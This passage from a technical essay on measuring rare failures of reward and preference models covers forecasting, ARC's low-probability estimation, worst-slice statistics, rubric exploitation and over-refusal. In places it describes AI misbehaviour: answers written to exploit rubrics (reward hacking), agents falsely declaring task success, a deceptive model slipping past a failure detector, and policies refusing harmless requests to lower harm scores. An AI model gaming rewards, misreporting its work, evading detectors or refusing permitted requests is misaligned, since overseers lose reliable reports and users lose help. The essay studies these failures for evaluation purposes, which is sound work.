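Jones and colleagues give their range as up to three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would cover six, and nothing confirms that the line stays straight that far. The method also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it accounts for more users but not for users who change their requests after seeing what works.

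Angell and colleagues combined this kind of forecast with importance sampling. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest elicitation probabilities among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the requests at random, which probably put rewordings of the same request in both parts. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

Label errors can distort such forecasts in an unexpected direction. The table shows the power law's forecasts for the earlier example with correct labels, with a preference model that misses half of all failures, and with one that wrongly flags one acceptable response in 10,000.

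| Labels | Probability that one query in 100 exceeds | Probability that one query in 1,000 exceeds | Forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.7% |
| Half of failures missed | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1.0% |
| False alarms, 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.07% |

Missing half of the failures hardly matters here. The false alarms make both measured probabilities too high but the forecast about 25 times too low, because they add the same amount to every query's probability and so hide how steeply the true risk rises toward the riskiest queries. If false alarms occurred on only a few queries, the forecast could instead be far too high.

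### Calculating the probability from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of a failure without finding an example of it. In its illustration, a model's action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once. If each is active on one input in 100, independently of the others, the probability is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$, which is too small for any test to measure. But this estimate depends on the features being independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be one in 100.

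A simple version of the approach approximates the distribution of a network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) one layer at a time, from input to output. The Center considers this version fundamentally flawed because it loses track of how the network computed each number. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the two results agree. The results always agree, but an estimator that treats them as independent coin flips puts the chance of agreement at 50%.

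Wu and Hilton, who worked at the Center, tested early methods on language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make the model output a particular token next. The true probabilities, which they measured with 4.3 billion random inputs, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

The main method that uses the model's internals splits each sample's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 samples into over four billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent, which uncorrelated parts need not be. Importance sampling gave better estimates at all three model sizes.

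Wu and Hilton still saw reasons to pursue internal methods. Importance sampling has to find failures, which can be impossible even when their probability is easy to estimate. For example, it is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output of SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, but one can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function's output as random. A developer could also train a model to lower an internal estimate of its failure probability, which might prevent failures that no search had found.

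In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same models and found that importance sampling often estimated the probabilities of the rarest tokens as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. Their internal method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

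Parulekar and Liu's method also works on activations, but it reaches the rare event in stages. For example, it can split a one-in-a-million event into six stages, each reached by one in ten cases from the stage before. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the older internal method on the two-layer model. The older method did best when underestimates counted much more, because it usually overestimated. For the rarest tokens, even the "true" probabilities are uncertain, since a rate of one in a billion means only about four occurrences in 4.3 billion inputs. Parulekar and Liu call their estimates diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

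The Center's team meanwhile moved to simpler networks with random weights, according to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimates based on the internals of such networks can be more efficient than sampling. The method starts from a known distribution of inputs and calculates averages, variances and higher-order statistics of the activations in each layer, without running any inputs through the network.

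In a test on rare events, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. Its relative error was under 30% at probabilities of about two in a million, which is 100 times lower than one in 5,695. It still beat every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695. This is the best evidence so far that the approach can work, but the networks were untrained and their inputs were random noise. Wu and colleagues list trained networks and real-world inputs as open problems. The Alignment Research Center has launched a public contest to improve the estimates, again for random networks.

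The Alignment Research Center plans to monitor a model's training, identify the structure the model learns, and use that structure to correct an estimator designed for random networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), written by one of the Center's researchers, reports that the Center does not yet fully understand any nontrivial case of such a correction. The Center has also spent very little time on real-world data or on choosing a mathematically defined measure of which outputs are good. A preference model might serve as that measure.

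Paul Christiano returned to lead the Center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically and using them to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He sees a significant chance that, if the approach fails, this will become clear within 6 to 12 months. He acknowledges that nobody can yet predict from the internals of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, how often it will solve randomly generated math problems, so researchers have to run it and count.

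Even a perfect calculation would depend on how one defines failure. The Center's proposal treats a learned failure detector as extra layers at the end of the model, so the estimate is the probability that the detector raises an alarm. If the detector has some chance of recognizing every kind of failure, the estimate may be too low but can still distinguish a model that sometimes causes harm deliberately from one that doesn't. If the detector can never recognize some failures, a deceptive model could cause them and still look safe.

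False alarms distort the estimated failure rate more when failures are rarer. If the true failure rate is one in a billion and a preference model used as the detector flags one acceptable response in a million, even an exact calculation of how often it flags responses would give about one in a million, a thousand times the true failure rate. Unlike a search, the calculation produces no flagged responses for a person to read and reject. Showing by random testing that the false-alarm rate is below one in a billion would take three billion acceptable responses with no flags.

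## Which failures each measure reveals

A failure estimate covers only the failures its detector recognizes, and other tests of a preference model also miss some failures. The table compares five measures on five kinds of failure. Average accuracy, the worst slice and CVaR come from a fixed set of labeled comparisons, while an adversarial search looks for new cases. A downstream test evaluates the responses of a policy trained or selected with the model's scores.

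| Failure | Average accuracy | Worst slice | CVaR | Adversarial search | Downstream policy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread noise | Yes | Adds nothing | Adds little | Finds examples, not the rate | Often misses it |
| Error confined to one slice | Barely | Yes, if the slice is named and large enough | Only if these mistakes count for more | If the search covers the slice | If the test prompts include the slice |
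| Rare severe prompt | No | No | Only if the prompt is in the sample | Best chance | Rarely |
| Over-scored kind of response | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, with an independent judge | Yes, at full optimization strength |
| Neglected group | No | Only if the slices are groups of people | Only if computed over people | No | Only if members of the group do the rating |

When mistakes are spread evenly, every slice has the same true error rate, so the worst slice's measured error is higher only by chance. CVaR with zero-one loss adds no information beyond the average, as with models A and B.

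Downstream tests can miss large differences in average accuracy. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train policies with 17 preference models. When the preference model suited the policy's base model and prompts, models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good policies. Picking the best of 16 responses was a more sensitive test. Across 113 preference models, its results correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark score.

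An error confined to a small slice barely changes the average. Model B gets 60% of dangerous requests wrong, but its average error would fall by only 1.1 points if it did as well on those as on ordinary requests. CVaR reveals such a slice if the loss weights mistakes by severity or the model's mistakes there have unusually large margins.

A prompt that makes up one in 100,000 requests is missing from about 90% of random test sets of 10,000. When it is missing, no slice or tail average includes it, however severe the failure. Downstream tests on random prompts have the same problem, and the 3/n rule limits what they can show when they find no failures. A search has the best chance of finding the prompt because it doesn't depend on random sampling.

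Over-scored responses are harder to catch because the test set may contain nothing like them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on other prompts and responses can mislead, because during policy training a preference model scores only the policy's own responses to the training prompts. Slicing by response length or format helps only with the kinds of response someone thought to include. A downstream test will produce the over-scored responses itself, but only if it optimizes as hard as the final system will. Measuring the tail excess of Gui and colleagues checks for the same failure and takes less work.

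Either way, someone other than the preference model has to judge the results, and a second model may not be enough. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), language models judging long research reports often relied on fresh-looking facts, specific detail or rich structure instead of the points the reference rubric required. Some biases were specific to one model family, so a vote among several families could reduce them, but the most common failure occurred with every judge.

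The overall average can stay flat while accuracy for a neglected group falls sharply, as in the experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues. A search also misses this failure because the response that the group dislikes looks fine to everyone else. CVaR can reveal it without group labels if it is calculated by averaging each person's errors and then averaging the results for the worst-served people. This requires many comparisons per person, because with only one each, CVaR again adds no information beyond the overall average.

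Testing whether a model predicts a group's preferences poorly requires data on that group's own choices. Comparing average scores across groups is not a substitute, because a difference in scores is not an error rate. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found significant differences between at least 23 of 28 pairs of demographic groups for every preference model it tested. The gap between the highest and lowest group average was 12% for one model and 263% for another, but these percentages depend on each model's arbitrary zero point.

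### Failures concentrated in a few questions

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 language models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or mismanagement. Without reference material, the models chose one of these high-risk options 12.0% of the time on average. On each of the 15 worst questions, more than half of the models did so, and on the worst one, 33 of 34 did. Those 15 questions make up 7.5% of the test but account for about 46% of all high-risk errors.

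Chance can't explain this, because if the same number of errors had fallen at random, typically about 10 of the 34 models would have answered the worst question incorrectly. Having three models vote didn't solve the problem, because all three chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions on average.

When the models received a report from a multi-step search instead of a single set of retrieved passages, their accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.1%, but the rate of wrong, clinically risky answers given with high confidence also rose, from 5.7% to 8.0%.

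The study tests policies, not preference models, because its models answered questions rather than scoring answers. A preference model built on one of these models might well overrate the same wrong answers, but the study can't show this.

A second experiment is closer to preference models. A rubric is a list of criteria with points for each, and developers increasingly have language models write rubrics and use the scores as rewards. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such rubrics on tasks that no honest answer can complete. One task is to give an exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the supplied documents report no prevention trials. A generated rubric gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that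 explained the problem scored 36.

In the main test, one language model wrote a rubric for each task, a second wrote an answer intended to score as high as possible, and a third graded that answer against the rubric. A fourth checked the answer against a prepared list of permitted and forbidden claims. A dishonest answer counted as an exploit if it scored at least as high as the honest one. Across 150 tasks, the rubrics of eleven models were exploited in 8% to 26% of cases.

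These averages hide large differences between kinds of task. For Claude Opus 4.8, the overall rate was 13%, but it was 52% on tasks with insufficient evidence and zero on tasks with a false premise. Each kind had 25 tasks, enough to rule out chance as the cause of a gap that wide.

The exploit rate also depends on which checker decides what counts as dishonest. Qin and colleagues kept one set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the model that checked for forbidden claims. The rate was 33% with one checker, 67% with another and 76% with a third. A worst-case figure from a search is therefore of little use unless the report names the checker.

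Searching for exploits gave very different results from selecting among ordinary answers. In a small test on 18 difficult tasks, a policy that never saw the rubric wrote five answers per task. At least one answer was honest on 13 of the tasks, and on all 13 the highest-scoring answer was honest. The rubrics could be exploited, but this test did not search for exploits. With only 13 tasks, the true failure rate could still be about 20%, and a policy generates far more than five answers during training.

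### Benchmarks that report more than an average

The best model that Malik and colleagues list on RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 84.1 overall. It scores 98.4 at recognizing on-topic answers but 66.3 at judging whether a response follows precise instructions.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether preference models can adapt to what different users want. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then wrote a prompt for each that only that response suits. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits the terse, formal response, while a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop suits the casual one. Of the 24 preference models tested, the best picked the right response from a pair 70% of the time, and none picked the right one out of four more than 49.3% of the time.

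Harder formats lower a model's score without necessarily exposing a new failure. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a model with 70% accuracy on pairs will pick the best of four about 47% of the time, so the second figure adds little to the first.

Zhou and Li's consistency test exposes a failure that pairwise accuracy misses. They reworded each prompt twice and counted how often all three versions led to the same ranking of four responses. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gave the same ranking 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model asked to rank the responses directly, had nearly the same pairwise accuracy but gave the same ranking only 16% of the time. The prompts and responses are synthetic, so the results may differ for real users, and nobody trained a policy to see whether these failures matter.

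Some benchmarks collect hard cases in a separate set. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,019 recordings of AI agents using computers, then asked 27 models to judge whether each agent had completed its task. On 284 hard cases, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%. Judges typically erred by believing an agent that wrongly declared success. The hard cases come mostly from recordings on which the human labelers had disagreed, so they are useful for finding weaknesses, but the 52% average doesn't measure how often judges are right in ordinary use.

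*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) has the most direct evidence on whether a preference model's worst category predicts how good the trained policy will be. They used nine preference models to train nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and collected 12,190 votes on the results from Chatbot Arena users. A preference model's lowest score across categories such as math, coding and hard prompts predicted these votes better than its average score did. For accuracy, the correlation reached 0.80 near the low end of the category scores.

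Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any category. That is plausible, but with nine models a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.96. They also rescaled each category before taking the minimum, so a model's lowest score is in the category where it did worst relative to the other eight models, and a category that is hard for every model would not stand out.

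Pooling can also mislead in the other direction. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of reward hacking, draws examples from several sources. A detector can get a good pooled score by separating obvious cheating in one source from obviously honest work in another, even if it does poorly within each source. The benchmark therefore also scores each source separately and averages the results.

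### Worst slices that are only bad luck

Suppose a preference model has a true error rate of 5% on every kind of prompt, and a developer tests it on 50 slices of 20 comparisons each. The chance that a given slice has at least four errors is 1.59%. The chance that at least one of the 50 does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0159)^{50} \approx 55\%.$$

The worst slice therefore typically shows an error rate of 20%, four times the true rate, and it shows at least 15% in 98% of such tests. About 18 slices will show no errors. A developer who collects new training data for the "worst" slice is responding to chance, because its true error rate is no higher than that of the other slices.

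Real problems are also easy to miss in this setup. If one slice had a true error rate of 20% and the other 49 stayed at 5%, the bad slice would show up as the clear worst only about 45% of the time.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common summaries of the differences between groups exaggerate those differences. For the variance between $K$ groups, the size of the error is known exactly:

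$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2,$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group $k$'s result. In the example, the true variance is zero, but the observed error rates have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. One can subtract an estimate of the last term. Bootstrapping, which measures uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, adds the same kind of noise again, so Lum and colleagues subtract a second correction. On a real dataset about incomes, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer were.

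The simplest way to correct a worst-slice score is to find the worst slice on one set of data and measure its error rate on another. In the example, 100 fresh comparisons from the selected slice would contain about five errors, or about 20 if the slice really had a 20% error rate. The fresh result is unbiased for that slice, although another slice could still be worse.

Qin and colleagues' results probably include a case of this effect. They also ran their test on 45 hard tasks, which they chose because at least two of three reference models had written exploitable rubrics for them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an exploit rate of 98% on these tasks with its first set of rubrics, but averaged 82% when it wrote new ones for the same tasks. The rates for the two other models retested this way fell by 8 and 14 points.

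*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) looked for information about demographic identity in 1,089 places inside a language model. It chose the best places using part of the data and reported their results on the rest. It also used a permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times and records the largest result each time. If such a test were applied to the 50 slices, four errors out of 20 would be unremarkable, and a slice would need six errors (30%) before chance became an unlikely explanation.

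A confidence interval for the worst slice must also account for the number of slices compared. The usual 95% interval for four errors out of 20 is 5.7% to 44%, which wrongly excludes the true rate of 5%. That interval is valid for a slice chosen in advance but not for the worst of 50. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a wrong interval among all 50 slices, which widens the interval to about 2% to 59%. The number of slices has to include every grouping the developer tried, not only those in the final report.

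With the same correction, even a slice with no errors in 20 comparisons could have a true error rate as high as 29%. To show that the rate is below 5%, each of the 50 slices would need 135 comparisons without an error, or more if the model makes some mistakes. Larger slices also make the raw worst score less misleading. With 500 comparisons per slice, the worst of the 50 would typically have a measured error rate of about 7%.

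Many published slices are too small to rank models reliably. The precise-instructions section of RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts, so the leading model's score of 66.3 has a margin of error of about seven points, and its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 61.9, could be chance. The strongest detectors in *RH-Detect* did worst on a category with at most 43 examples, and *RH-Detect* describes the results for that category as indicative only.

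Lum and colleagues warn that dropping small slices can exclude groups that are already marginalized. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into two southern African languages, offers a sensible compromise. It will rank systems on 180 items and publish results for slices of about nine items with confidence intervals and a warning, but the slice results won't count toward the rankings. For overlapping groups, *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) proposes a measure that limits the bias over every combination of traits at once and needs exponentially fewer samples than standard distances.

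### Lower harm through more refusals

A policy can improve its worst harm score by refusing more requests. Suppose a test has 1,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous, 30 are harmless but sound alarming, and 950 are ordinary. One policy gives harmful help with two of the dangerous requests and refuses one of the alarming but harmless ones. Another refuses everything that sounds alarming, including all 20 dangerous requests and all 30 alarming but harmless ones.

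| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to dangerous requests | 10% | 0% |
| Refusals of harmless but alarming requests | 3% | 100% |
| All errors | 0.3% | 3% |

A developer who measures only harm will choose the second policy. If unneeded refusals count as errors and the alarming requests form their own slice, the worst-slice error is 10% for the first policy and 100% for the second. With a severity-weighted average, the second policy is better only if a harmful answer counts for more than 14.5 unneeded refusals. A developer needs the rates of both harmful answers and unneeded refusals to make that comparison.

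Some harm scores reward behavior even less useful than refusing. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looks for prompts that cause no failure in five attempts but at least one within 150. In its safety test, refusals and gibberish both count as passes, so a policy that answered every prompt with random letters would get a perfect score.

Preference models can have the same fault, and current benchmarks may not detect it. Malik and colleagues describe their Safety domain as a test of complying or refusing correctly. But each item has one noncompliant response and three compliant ones, and only one of the four is correct, so the correct response appears always to be the noncompliant one. If so, a preference model that favored every refusal would score 100%. RMGAP's Safety domain has only harmless prompts, and Zhou and Li removed responses with standard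 refusal phrases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B picks the right response out of four 94% of the time in Malik and colleagues' Safety domain and 53% of the time in RMGAP's, but neither result shows whether it would prefer a helpful answer to an unneeded refusal.

Qin and colleagues included that comparison. They wrote 48 answerable tasks, many of which resemble the impossible ones, and gave each a correct answer, a polished refusal and a confident wrong answer. Rubrics from three models ranked the correct answer first in all 144 cases. A crude rubric that rewards decisive answers also passed, so the test detects only gross over-caution.

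Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the exploit rate on the 45 hard tasks from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5 and by smaller, statistically insignificant amounts for two other models. The experiment did not test whether the new rubrics also rewarded unneeded refusals, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better judgment and how much from caution.

### Measures to report together

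A harm rate should appear next to the rate of unneeded refusals on similar harmless requests, measured on the same policy. Likewise, results for a judge that accepts or rejects work should include both how often it accepts failures and how often it rejects successes. In Sun and colleagues' full set, 57% of the recordings show failures, so a judge that rejected everything would be right 57% of the time and would never accept a failed run. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on successes and on failures, would be 50%.

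A report of average accuracy should also describe the test mix and give results for slices named in advance, with the number of comparisons in each. It should include a second result for the worst slice, from fresh data. If the slices are groups of people, each group's labels must come from its members. CVaR is worth adding if the loss reflects severity, and the report should state the loss and $\alpha$.

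A search result should include the number of attempts, the judge, and an estimate of how often users would encounter the failure. A downstream test should use the planned number of drafts or KL penalty strength.

For models A and B, such a report would add 95% intervals to the error rates on dangerous requests, 2% to 9% for A and 53% to 67% for B. The gap between these intervals is too large to be selection noise, even if the developer had looked at 50 slices. Determining how much harm B's mistakes would do still requires reading the pairs or testing a policy.
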